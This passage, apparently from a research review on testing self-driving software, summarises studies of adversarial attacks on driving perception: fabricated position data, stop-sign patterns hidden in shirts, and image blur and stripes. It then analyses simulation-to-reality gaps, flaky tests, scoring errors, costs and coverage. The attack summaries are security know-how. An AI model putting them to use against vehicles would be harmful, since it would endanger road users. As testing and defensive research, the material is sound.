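Some recent attacks do change how the car drives. The false-data attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (May 2026) shifts another vehicle's apparent position by up to half a metre per frame. The target car ran modular software with a working tracker.

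The researchers first scored the attack on recorded drives. The shifts produced an error of about 1.4 metres in the tracked position, which the prediction module amplified to between 3 and 5 metres. The shifted vehicle's predicted path came within 3 metres of the target car, close enough for driving software to brake hard, in 19% to 50% of cases on simulator recordings but only 7% to 11% on real ones. The target car could not react in either type of recording.

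They then ran the attack in closed loop in CARLA. When the attack made a vehicle in the next lane seem to move across, the target car braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs, losing about half its speed within a second on average. When it made a stopped vehicle seem to be out of the way, the car braked late in 4 of 10 runs, and in the worst case it was 0.1 seconds from impact. With so few runs, the true rates could be from about 43% to 95% for false braking and 12% to 74% for late braking. The closed-loop percentages aren't directly comparable with those from recordings, which count predicted distances instead of braking.

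Tracking gave little protection here because the errors were consistent from frame to frame. A tracker is good at discarding detections that flicker on and off, but it follows a vehicle that seems to move steadily sideways, because real lane changes look like that.

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a car stop for a sign that did not exist by dressing simulated pedestrians in T-shirts with a stop-sign pattern disguised as a red flower. They used SimLingo because, of the 27 driving systems they considered, it was the only one that stopped for real stop signs and drove on where there were none. SimLingo also describes what it sees in words, so they could count how often it reported a stop sign.

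With one standing pedestrian in the patterned shirt, SimLingo reported stop signs about 18 times per run, compared with 10 for a plain shirt. Yet the car did not come to a full stop for a supposed sign in any of ten runs, whether the pedestrian stood still or walked. When two pedestrians each wearing half of the pattern walked alongside the car, it stopped in 5 of 10 runs, but it never stopped when the same two stood still. According to the researchers, walking kept the pattern in view longer, so the car had slowed down before it reached the junction.

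The evidence that movement matters is fairly good. Across all seven combinations of shirts, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs with two walking pedestrians and in none of 70 with two standing ones. The evidence that the hidden pattern matters is weak. The car stopped once in ten runs for two walking pedestrians in plain shirts, and three times in ten for two in shirts with an ordinary picture of the flower. With only ten runs each, chance could explain the differences between one, three and five stops.

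Sahu and colleagues disturbed the whole camera image instead of a single object. They tested two end-to-end systems, TransFuser and InterFuser, on their 1,130-metre route. Continuous blur cut TransFuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and InterFuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, cut TransFuser's score to 36, but InterFuser still scored 70. The researchers attribute InterFuser's smaller losses to a built-in safety controller, which also made it drive so cautiously that it ran out of time even without an attack.

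Other disturbances gave erratic results. Strong coloured stripes in every frame left TransFuser almost stationary, with a score of 0.26. Stripes in every fourth frame had no effect on its score of 100, but stripes in every eleventh frame cut it to 21.6. InterFuser scored 100 in three of its nine tests with stripes, a higher score than it got without an attack.

Chance probably explains much of this. Most of the scores are exactly what a few infractions in a single run would produce. A score of 60 matches one collision with a vehicle and 21.6 matches three, so one unlucky encounter in dense traffic can lower the score by 40 points. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to attribute to chance, and it happened to both systems. Ranking the milder attacks would require repeated runs on more routes.

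### Attacks scored on recorded drives

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacked four planners that choose a path from a fixed list of candidates. It scored the chosen paths on NAVSIM, without closing the loop. Slight changes to the front-camera image raised the collision rate from 1–11% to 26–51%, depending on the planner. The paper reports an attack success rate of 100% for all four.

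That success rate is hard to interpret. On one recorded drive, a patch with a random texture also had a 100% success rate against one of the planners, although it left the collision rate unchanged and barely changed the overall score. Even a tiny drop in score apparently counts as a success. The collision rates are more informative, but they apply to a car that follows one bad plan for four seconds. A moving car would replan many times in that period, and might correct the mistake or make another from a worse position.

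The attack also needed one to two seconds of computing for each image, which is too slow to alter a live camera feed frame by frame. A fixed patch needs no computing during the drive, but it had much less effect. Over many recorded drives, it raised the collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% for the most affected planner, and only from 9.3% to 10.7% for another. Bouzidi and colleagues show that small image changes can push these planners towards a dangerous path, but measuring how often a car would crash as a result requires a closed-loop test.

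### Why steering networks pass errors on

The stop-sign results seem to conflict with those for steering networks, where 74 of the 76 drives with large errors on images were also unsafe in closed loop. This is partly because a modular car has a tracker that can compensate when the detector misses an object in one frame. A network that outputs a steering angle has no such stage after it, so each error directly affects the steering.

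By a rough calculation, if a network steers 10 degrees wrong for one frame at 30 miles per hour and 20 frames a second, and the wheels follow at once, a car with axles 2.7 metres apart turns by about 2.5 degrees. It keeps that heading error until a later output corrects it. Real wheels take time to turn, which reduces the effect of a single bad output, but several in the same direction would still turn the car.

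In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used small robot cars of this direct kind. A network picks a target point on the road from each camera image, and a simple controller steers towards it, with no tracker in between. When they projected false lane lines onto the track, the steering deviated strongly from normal. They cite the stop-sign study as a reason to test on moving hardware. The two results are compatible, because the robot cars lack the tracker that made up for missed detections in the simulated car. The robot cars also travelled at only 1 to 2 metres a second, and a change in steering is a milder outcome than a crash.

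The steering score was the average error over a whole drive, so a high score usually meant the network was wrong for much of the way. The stop-sign score was the average miss rate over all distances, including those from which the car still had plenty of time to stop. A large steering error was therefore more likely to affect the drive than a high miss rate, even without any difference in the software.

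In two cases, however, the type of software mattered less than whether the errors lasted and pointed the same way until the car had to act. SimLingo, an end-to-end system, kept driving past a single pedestrian whose shirt it repeatedly reported as a stop sign. The car that received false data from another vehicle had a full modular system, and its prediction module made the error larger. None of these studies ran the same attack against a modular system and a direct one on the same road, which would show how much protection the tracker itself provides.

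## What do full-mission simulations miss?

Full-mission simulations can miss a fault when another part of the system, or the route itself, keeps it from causing harm. This is called masking. For example, if a detector keeps missing a stop sign but the tracker makes up for it, the mission counts as a pass, even if the tracker could not do so on a faster road. A simulated mission can also give the wrong result because the simulator differs from the road, and running it again may give a different result.

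### Faults that a route does not expose

Suppose a car detects pedestrians in dark clothing only within 20 metres, takes half a second to react, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 25 miles per hour it stops in 16 metres, so missions through slow streets end without a collision even when such a pedestrian steps out. At 35 miles per hour it needs 28 metres to stop, and it would still be moving at about 22 miles per hour when it hit a dark-clothed pedestrian standing in the lane. A mission on the faster road would still end without a collision if nobody in dark clothing stepped out. Driving more of the same routes would not reveal the fault, but testing the detector on a few dozen images of dark-clothed pedestrians 20 to 40 metres away would.

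The closest measured case comes from *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), which tested a small robot car on an indoor track. The car's modular software found obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points. With two obstacles on straight stretches, the car completed all five runs. With one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, the car failed in four of eight runs, twice by leaving the track and twice by hitting an obstacle. When the planner instead received the true obstacle positions from a motion-capture system, the car completed all eight runs.

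The failures therefore came from perception, and the runs on the easier layout had shown no sign of them. The researchers did not report how accurate perception was on that layout, so it may have worked properly there or made errors that did not cause a failure. A tester who saw only those five clean runs could not have told which.

Testers can deal with masking by looking for perception errors as well as crashes during the mission. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) searched simulated drives for perception failures in Apollo, then assessed how each failure affected the whole system. A tester who keeps both results has a record even of errors that did no harm on that drive.

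### Differences between simulation and the road

In their review of the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues write that a simulator creates false confidence by hiding failures if it is easier than reality, and raises false alarms if it is harder or wrong. False alarms make engineers spend time on failures that would not happen on a road. The simulator can differ from reality in the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the car's estimate of its own position, the car's movement, or the computer that runs the software.

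Software can depend on the particular sensors it was developed with, and a simulation that copies those sensors will not show this. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, moved a published camera detector to a real vehicle with five cameras. Even with the correct camera positions, it scored only 0.041 for vehicles on mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections. The detector had learned patterns specific to the height and frame rate of its original cameras. After the researchers redrew the images to match those cameras and corrected for these patterns, it scored 0.420 without retraining.

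*Mind the Gap!* was an early attempt to measure how often results carry over from simulation to a physical car. The researchers built a digital copy of a 1:16 scale car and its 11-metre track, and tested three designs of lane-keeping network. They altered the camera images with changes such as noise, blur and artificial weather, or with a computed pattern meant to steer the car the wrong way. They ran each of 321 combinations for one lap in simulation and one on the real track, and rated each lap by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered, and how early this happened.

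| Disturbance | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur, weather and similar (285 tests) | 165 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
| Computed steering attack (36 tests) | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

Under the ordinary disturbances, the car failed nearly as many laps in simulation (197) as in reality (206). The failures were worse in reality, where the car left the track for good 191 times, compared with 152 in simulation. Individual test results also matched less closely than these totals suggest. Of 86 tests that the car passed in simulation, it failed 25 on the real track.

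However, for each design the researchers trained one network on simulated images and another on real images, so some of the disagreement may come from the networks instead of the simulator. They also ran only one lap per test in each environment, so they could not separate the reality gap from ordinary variation between laps.

The 2025 study by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco avoids the first problem by using the same software in every test setup. They tested the modular system and an end-to-end network that they had trained on nearly 180,000 real images. They compared the real car with three substitutes: a full simulation, the real car driving on simulated sensor data, and mixed reality, in which a computer added virtual obstacles to the data from the real car's own sensors. The table shows how many runs ended with the car leaving its lane or hitting an obstacle.

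| Software and layout | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
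| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

The simulation was wrong in three of the six cases. On the bend, it overstated the end-to-end network's risk of failure and understated the modular system's. The simulated images looked unlike the real ones, with a structural similarity of about 0.2 (1 means identical), and the network had been trained only on real images. The modular result is less certain, because a difference as large as four failures in eight runs against none in eight would occur about 8% of the time even if the true failure rates were equal.

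The researchers replayed the same recorded commands on the real and simulated cars. The real car turned left with an average radius of 1.79 metres and right with a radius of 1.14 metres. The simulated car turned more tightly, with a radius of 0.98 metres in both directions. This mismatch mattered less than the sensor differences, probably because the controller kept correcting the car's path. When the modular software received true obstacle positions, its simulated and real paths on the harder layout differed by 0.25 metres, down from 1.37.

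Neither study included moving traffic, so they provide no evidence about how simulated road users behave differently from real ones. Both also used toy-sized cars at low speed. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco expect similar problems with full-sized vehicles and industrial simulators, but not to the same degree.

### The same test in two simulators

If simulators were accurate enough, they would agree with each other. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* by testing PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene deliberately simple, with a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. In each simulator, a search algorithm varied the speeds and the pedestrian's starting point and direction until it had produced 400 collisions or near misses.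 They counted a scenario as unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

| Scenarios found in | Unsafe there | Still unsafe in the other | Safe there | Still safe in the other | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 | 171 | 133 | 53% |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 164 | 164 | 94% |

The two simulators agreed on 53% of the scenarios that came from PreScan and 94% of those that came from the other simulator. A search for failures may favour scenarios that depend on quirks of the simulator it runs in, but that alone does not explain why agreement was so much lower for the PreScan scenarios. A single agreement figure for a pair of simulators means little unless the reader knows how the testers chose the scenarios.

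In 106 of the 151 PreScan scenarios that stopped being unsafe, the pedestrian no longer came close to the car. PeVi gives warnings but never brakes, so this difference must come from how the two set-ups moved the car and the pedestrian. In the other 45, the encounter was still dangerous but PeVi detected the pedestrian. The pedestrians' clothes and arm movements differed between the set-ups, as did the simulators' sensor models, and any of these differences could explain the detections.

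Borg and colleagues also looked for conditions that explained the failures, as an engineer would to decide what to fix. Only one condition held in both simulators: PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scenario with the car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour or more.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used three simulators (BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey) to search for roads on which three lane-keeping networks would leave their lane. When they searched with one simulator, 47% of the failures they checked also occurred in the other two in all five reruns. When they searched with two at once and kept only the failures common to both, 70% also occurred in the third.

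Part of this improvement comes from the measurement method. To be confirmed, a failure from one simulator had to recur in two others, while a failure from a pair had already passed one comparison and needed only one more. The best pair also depended on the network being tested. BeamNG with Donkey had a confirmation rate of 99% for one network and 25% for another.

### The same test run twice

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports five runs of one CARLA scenario with the same random seed, two of them started with the same command. The five runs produced two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. They were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine gave different results. The lower score is 0.60 times the higher one, and 0.60 is the older scoring formula's penalty for one more collision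 with a vehicle.

Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its simulated tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, because of bugs in the simulator and the way it draws images. The share probably depends heavily on how many scenarios are close calls, since a car that clears a parked van by two centimetres in one run may hit it in the next.

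The variation between repeated runs has several sources. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) points out that CARLA runs on a game engine whose makers tuned it for smooth graphics rather than repeatable drives. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 30 identical simulations gave different results even without simulated sensor noise. The researchers identified two causes. Parts of the software exchanged messages without waiting for each other, so small differences in computing time changed the outcome, and the motion controller's optimiser did not always return the same answer.

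Closed-loop driving makes such differences grow. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports that calculations on graphics processors changed a system's first plan in HUGSIM by a few centimetres, after which the runs diverged. The score for a single scene varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points, or 16 points when the researchers used a different model of processor. If the variation is independent, two runs of one scene would typically differ by about 17 points even on the same kind of processor. The noise moves the average over 420 scenes by less than one point, so the benchmark can rank systems, but a single run is weak evidence of how well a system handles a particular scene.

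Open-loop scoring largely avoids this problem. In *SUV* (2026), six repeats of the NAVSIM test with a fixed network and random seed all scored 90.84. The software plans only once per scene, so there are no later decisions for a tiny difference to affect.

Flaky tests can lead engineers to dismiss real faults. Suppose a car crashes in 30% of runs of a test. Two runs will disagree 42% of the time, and an engineer who repeats the test once after a crash will see a clean run 70% of the time. Dismissing the crash as a simulator glitch would hide a serious weakness. The 2022 study on test selection discarded its flaky tests, which is reasonable when building a clean dataset. In a safety test, discarding them may remove the situations that the software can only just handle. Repeating each test and reporting the share of runs that fail is more informative, though it multiplies the simulation time.

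### Tests that skip perception

Generating realistic camera and lidar data takes time, so some simulators skip it and give the planner the exact position of every object. The planner then never has to handle a missed pedestrian, a false detection or a position that is half a metre off. On the small car's harder layout, the software had no failures when it was given the true obstacle positions, so a test that supplied them would have passed software that failed half its runs on the real track.

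*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple and detailed simulators on 592 scenarios. It tested Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware, in CARLA with simulated lidar and in a simple simulator that supplied true object positions and used a bicycle model for the car's motion. It also tested the path planner FrenetiX in BeamNG and in CommonRoad, a lightweight two-dimensional simulator. Verdicts from the simple and detailed simulators matched in 78.5% of Autoware Mini scenarios and 62.3% of FrenetiX scenarios.

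Most of this agreement was on scenarios that the car passed. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. Of the scenarios in which at least one simulator reported a failure, both did in roughly 4% to 7%. The researchers write that the simple simulators missed failures more often than they reported false ones, but their precision and recall figures imply the opposite, so it is unclear which error was more common.

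Their other results show that the simple simulator can both produce failures that don't occur in a detailed simulator and miss failures that do. Searching the simple simulator alone, they ran about 613 tests per search of a scenario in which another car cuts in, and none of the failures they found recurred in CARLA. A search of the same length in CARLA ran only 320 tests but found 129 failures. They also reran a sample of tests that the car had passed in the simple simulator, this time in the detailed one. In the pedestrian-braking scenario, 20% of these tests turned out to be failures, and for FrenetiX 16% did.

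The missing sensor data cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the simple simulators also used simpler physics. FrenetiX only plans paths, so the physics probably accounts for much of its disagreement. Separating the effects of sensor data and physics would require a detailed physics engine that supplies true object positions. The simple tests also ran only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones.

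### False alarms and crashes without a clear cause

A simulated crash can come from the driving software, the simulated traffic, the simulator itself or the code that records the result. For example, when recorded cars hit cautious systems from behind, the fault is in the traffic. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a tool that searches for scenarios in which a car drives badly, found 33 new bugs, including faults in both the simulator and the driving software.

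The code that measures failures can also change a study's conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated a 2023 experiment by Haq and colleagues, in which a method that learned how to provoke failures had found many more of them than random changes to the scene. Giamattei and colleagues found a setting in the code that controlled how the simulator registered collisions. For the random method, this setting counted a collision only if the measured distance between two objects reached zero, so it missed many real collisions in which the distance came close to zero but never reached it.

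The learning method's apparent advantage over the random method came from how collisions were counted. Both methods were run on TransFuser in CARLA, 20 times on each of three routes. With distance measurements alone, the random method averaged 1.7, 5.5 and 1.1 violations on the three routes. With the simulator's collision sensors switched on, it averaged 6.2, 15.4 and 5.3, almost the same as the learning method's 6.2, 16.4 and 5.5.

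Once engineers know that a crash is real, they must find its cause. One method is to replace a module's output with the true values and rerun the test, as Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco did with obstacle positions. If the crash disappears, the fault was probably in the replaced module. This does not work for an end-to-end network that has no separate perception output to replace.

Another method is delta debugging, in which engineers remove parts of a failing test, such as one vehicle at a time, and keep each removal if the test still fails. This is unreliable for flaky tests, which fail only on some runs. If a crash occurs in 70% of runs, the chance of seeing it in each of 20 single runs is $0.7^{20}$, or less than 0.1%. The engineer will therefore almost certainly conclude at some step that a harmless detail was essential. Repeating each step until a crash occurs, up to five times,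 raises the chance of getting all 20 steps right to about 95%, but may take 100 runs.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies this problem in a lift controller and a wheeled robot. The lift simulator always behaves the same way, but the controller uses a random search to assign lifts. In the robot, the variation comes from the surrounding computing set-up. If a self-driving car's planner is the source of the randomness, the real car will have it too, and making the simulator repeatable will not remove it.

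### High scores that hide a missing skill

An overall driving score can hide a car's failure in a rarer situation if the car does well in common ones. *Beyond Infraction Scores* tested whether cars could judge if a gap was passable. The researchers measured how often a car drove through cleanly when it could and how often it stopped when it should. They call the average of these two rates decision accuracy.

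The three best systems ranked in the same order by driving score and by decision accuracy, but the rest did not. A system called BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score, 71.8, and the lowest decision accuracy, 0.26. It did worse at this task than a car that always stopped, which would have a decision accuracy of 0.50 because it would get every blocked gap right and every open gap wrong. Reporting results separately for each skill would reveal such a weakness, but only for skills the tester thought to include.

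### What the proposed remedies fix

One remedy is to build simulators from recordings of real streets, as HUGSIM does, which makes the images realistic at least along the recorded path. This improves how the scene looks, which was the main problem for the end-to-end network in the small-car study, but not how the car moves. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco also warn that neural rendering can add artefacts or false details, and that it slows tests.

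A test can be unrealistic even when its scenes look realistic. *VLG-Drive* uses a version of HUGSIM that pauses until each plan is ready, so software that is too slow for a real road is not penalized. *VLG-Drive* also had to leave out 16 scenarios that the simulator could not run. Results still depend on the choice of simulator, as LaWanle's turning tests in three reconstructed worlds showed.

Requiring several simulators to agree can reduce false alarms. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco showed that failures common to two simulators are more likely to appear in a third, but they did not test those failures on a real car, and three simulators can share a mistake. The rule can also discard real failures. The modular software on the small car failed half its real runs on the harder layout but none of its simulated ones, so requiring that simulator to agree would have hidden a real fault. Failures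 that appear in only one simulator are therefore better treated as candidates for a physical test than discarded.

Comparing a simulation with real driving is the most direct way to check it. Replaying recorded commands shows whether a simulated car moves like the real one, and this exposed the small car's uneven steering without running any driving software. Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the real car in all six cases, but it kept most of the real setup, including the car, the track and the sensor data apart from the obstacles. It therefore still needs a physical vehicle and a safe place to drive. In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 61 of 235 studies measured more than one of sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes.

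Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco suggest replaying simulated failures with a real vehicle. This would catch false alarms but not false confidence, which can only be found by repeating tests that the car passed in simulation. In *Mind the Gap!*, the car passed 25 tests in simulation that it failed on the track, and a tester who repeated only the simulated failures would have missed all of them.

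## What does each kind of test cost, and how much does it cover?

Repeating runs or adding a second simulator makes full-mission results more trustworthy, but it multiplies the running time of tests that are already slow. To compare the two kinds of test, Ul Haq and colleagues simulated more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours. Each scenario took as long as 20 to 30 minutes on a desktop with an Intel i9-9900K processor and an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, depending on the road's length and the car's speed.

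Besides paying for computing, a tester may have to label images, build scenarios, connect the driving software to the test and examine the failures.

### Computing time

A single-frame test runs the software once. Gao and colleagues report that the version of openpilot in *Lao Siji* takes a median of 42 milliseconds per frame on an Nvidia RTX 3090. The NAVSIM test set has 12,146 scenes, according to *PlanWAM* (2026). At that speed, processing one frame from each scene would take about eight and a half minutes, not counting the time to load the images and score the answers.

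A closed-loop test runs the software again at every step. The table applies the same 42 milliseconds to tests of different lengths.

| Test | Times the software runs | Software time at 42 ms |
|---|---|---|
| One NAVSIM scene | 1 | 0.04 s |
| One scene in NAVSIM's second version | 13 | 0.5 s |
| 8 seconds in the nuPlan simulator | 80 | 3.4 s |
| 15 seconds in nuPlan | 150 | 6.3 s |
| A 1,130-metre CARLA route at 10 metres a second | About 2,260 | 95 s |

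*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced the second version of NAVSIM, in which the driving system makes one plan from the recorded scene and about 12 more from computer-generated views. *NAVSIM* used the 15-second drives to check its score against closed-loop results, but only on a small set of scenes because the drives take a lot of computing.

These times don't include running the simulator, which has to move the traffic and draw the camera images. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues found that simulations of a camera-based system ran about 15 times slower than those of a system without cameras (*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, 2018).

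*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a safety layer to existing driving systems and tests them in CARLA on Fail2Drive, a set of 200 routes. The median run took 9.88 minutes to simulate 44.4 seconds, about 13 times slower than real time. Some of the delay may come from the safety layer, which consults a large vision-language model when it rejects the car's plans. If the average run takes about as long as the median, one pass over all 200 routes would take about 33 hours on one machine.

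CARLA usually advances 0.05 simulated seconds per step, according to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), so each step took about two-thirds of a second in real time. The CARLA Leaderboard makes the simulator wait for the driving software at every step, so slow software lengthens the test.

Wang and colleagues, who compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, report that a closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours per model and that open-loop evaluation is orders of magnitude faster. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), which tests vision-language models (models that take in images and answer in words), is an exception. On Nvidia A800 processors, its open-loop questions took 48 to 144 GPU-hours per model (hours of work by one graphics processor), while 100 closed-loop scenarios took 36 to 72. Open-loop testing can take more computing time when the model is slow and the set of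 questions is large compared with the set of drives.

Simulators that reconstruct recorded streets need extra computing before the first test. *CARLA-GS* (2026) takes about two hours on one Nvidia RTX 4090 to rebuild a scene from 100 frames and three cameras, not counting the preparation of depth maps and other inputs. Generating a dangerous event in that scene takes about a minute, and simulating it in CARLA usually takes less than a minute. One computer could therefore rebuild a street and simulate a hundred events on it in under six hours, but rebuilding 175 streets would take about 350 hours. *DecoupleGS* (2026) tests UniAD and VAD on the same model of graphics card, using 25 recorded clips and 20 vehicle models that testers can place in them.

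Rendering the reconstructed scenes also takes time. *Real2Sim* (2026) lists about 28.6 frames a second for two rebuilt scenes. If each frame is a single camera image, a simulation of a car with five cameras that needs ten sets of images a second would run at just over half of real-time speed.

### Labels, scenarios, connections and failures

Real images take the most labelling work, because people usually have to draw or check the boxes around objects. Assuming one minute per image, labelling 10,000 images would take 167 hours. The software in *Lao Siji* would process the same images in seven minutes.

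Scenarios take effort to design, but a tester can reuse them. Ul Haq and colleagues built a model of 32 scene settings and had to add rules that exclude impossible combinations. One rule limits the car to 20 kilometres an hour on steep curved roads. After that, a program could generate as many scenarios as they wanted.

Connecting the software is also mostly one-time work, but mistakes here can spoil every later result. Ul Haq and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results even before they connected any network to the simulator. Chauffeur's root-mean-square error on the original test recording was 0.092 instead of the published 0.058, which they attribute to different versions of Python and other software libraries.

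*Comfortably Stuck* found errors of this kind in Bench2Drive's own code. The default controller can override a system's steering and point the car towards the next target on the route, which can differ substantially from the targets the system saw in training. The comfort score mostly measured how long the car stood still (the two had a correlation of 0.97 across eight systems). A team that did not check for these problems could spend weeks improving the wrong thing.

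Engineers must then examine the failures. In the main comparison by Ul Haq and colleagues, 83% of the drives were unsafe. At that rate, 700 scenarios would produce about 580 failures, and an engineer would need 290 hours to examine them, assuming half an hour each. A single-frame test with a million images and a 1% error rate produces 10,000 failures. Engineers can sort these by distance, weather or type of object and look at a sample, but a rare kind of error may not appear in the sample.

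### What 350 hours of computing buys

Suppose a tester has one computer for 350 hours. At half an hour per scenario, that is enough for 700 scenarios. If a network takes 10 milliseconds per frame, the same time is enough for

$$\frac{350 \times 3{,}600}{0.01} = 126 \text{ million frames}$$

That is 180,000 frames for every scenario. This assumes 10 milliseconds per frame. At the 42 milliseconds measured for *Lao Siji*, the total falls to 30 million frames.

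The ratio flatters single-frame tests because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a detector that finds a sign in one will probably find it in the next. Statisticians use a simple formula to estimate how many independent observations such data are worth. If $n$ frames come in clips of $m$ frames, and the results for two frames of the same clip have a correlation of $r$, the effective number is

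$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

For ten-second clips, $m$ is 200. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, the 126 million frames are worth about 1.25 million independent ones. That is still a large number, but it reduces the apparent advantage by 99%.

The tester also needs to have that many frames. The Udacity test recording that Ul Haq and colleagues used has 5,614 images, which is less than five minutes of driving. At 10 milliseconds each, a network would process them all in under a minute, and more computing time would help only if the tester found new images or altered the old ones. Labelling limits the tester more, because at one minute per image, even 1.25 million frames would take one person about 21,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work.

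### What coverage means

Coverage is the share of some list of possibilities that a set of tests includes. Testers use very different lists, so a figure of 90% means little unless you know which list it refers to.

For neural networks, one measure is neuron coverage, the share of neurons (the small units that make up a network's layers) that at least one test image activates above a chosen threshold. If 900 of 1,000 neurons pass the threshold, coverage is 90%. DeepXplore, the tool that searched for images on which several networks disagreed, made this measure popular. It doesn't measure whether the network's answers were right. It also counts a neuron as covered after a single activation, although that neuron may contribute to an error only in combination with others.

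Another list contains image conditions such as fog, blur and darkness. The SegFormer test covered all 30 alterations on its list, at all five strengths, but only on one stretch of road.

To measure how much a set of scenarios covers, testers often count the combinations of settings it includes. Ul Haq and colleagues' model has 32 settings, which form 496 pairs. Each scenario tests one combination of values for every pair at once, so 90 scenarios were enough to include every possible pair of values. Testing every full combination would take more than $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, scenarios, and running that many at half an hour each would take about 245,000 years.

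A set of tests that covers every pair will include rain on a bend, for example. It may not include a fault that needs five particular conditions together. If each of those five settings has three values, only one combination in $3^5 = 243$ triggers the fault. Treating the 90 scenarios as random, the chance that at least one contains the combination is

$$1 - \left(\frac{242}{243}\right)^{90} \approx 31\%$$

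*BLUE* reports that Bench2Drive's 220 routes include 44 types of situation, 23 weather conditions and 12 towns. The routes can cover at most 22% of the 1,012 pairs of situation and weather, and at most 1.8% of the 12,144 combinations of situation, weather and town, though some pairs may be impossible in some towns.

The operational design domain is the list closest to what a developer promises. Tang and colleagues describe it as a restriction that developers place on the system at the design stage, for example to certain roads or weather. To organise such conditions, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, refer to a published scheme with six layers:

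- road geometry
- road furniture and rules
- temporary changes, such as roadworks
- moving objects
- environmental conditions
- digital information

The percentage covered depends on how finely the tester divides each layer. One drive in drizzle is enough to cover rain if it is listed as a single category, but covering five listed intensities of rain takes at least five drives.

Distance is the easiest measure to count. The table uses route lengths from *PlanT 2.0* (2025).

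| CARLA test set | Routes | Average length | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 220 | 150 m | 33 km |
| Longest6 v2 | 36 | About 1.5 km | 54 km |
| Official validation routes | 20 | 12.4 km | 248 km |

Bench2Drive has the shortest total distance but includes the most types of situation, 44 compared with 36 on the official validation routes. Total distance doesn't measure variety, because a kilometre of empty road counts as much as a kilometre of busy junctions, and repeating a route adds distance without adding a new place.

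### Does more coverage find more faults?

There is little direct evidence of how much covering every pair helps. Ul Haq and colleagues found many unsafe drives with their 90 scenarios, but they did not compare these with 90 scenarios chosen another way.

*ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a contest between five tools that pick simulated driving tests. The organisers had 32,580 tests with known results, in 36 groups. In each group, the tools could learn from 80% of the tests and had to choose, from the other 20%, the tests most likely to fail. The organisers also measured how varied the chosen roads were.

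| Method | Chosen tests that failed | Road diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 80% | 0.036 |
| DRVN Tool | 74% | 0.040 |
| Graph Selector | 54% | 0.035 |
| CertiFail | 52% | 0.030 |
| DETOUR | 47% | 0.038 |
| Random choice | 38% | 0.039 |

The best tool found failures at twice the rate of random choice and needed 58% less simulation time per failure, but its roads were slightly less diverse. Across the six methods, diversity was almost uncorrelated with the failure rate (rank correlation −0.09).

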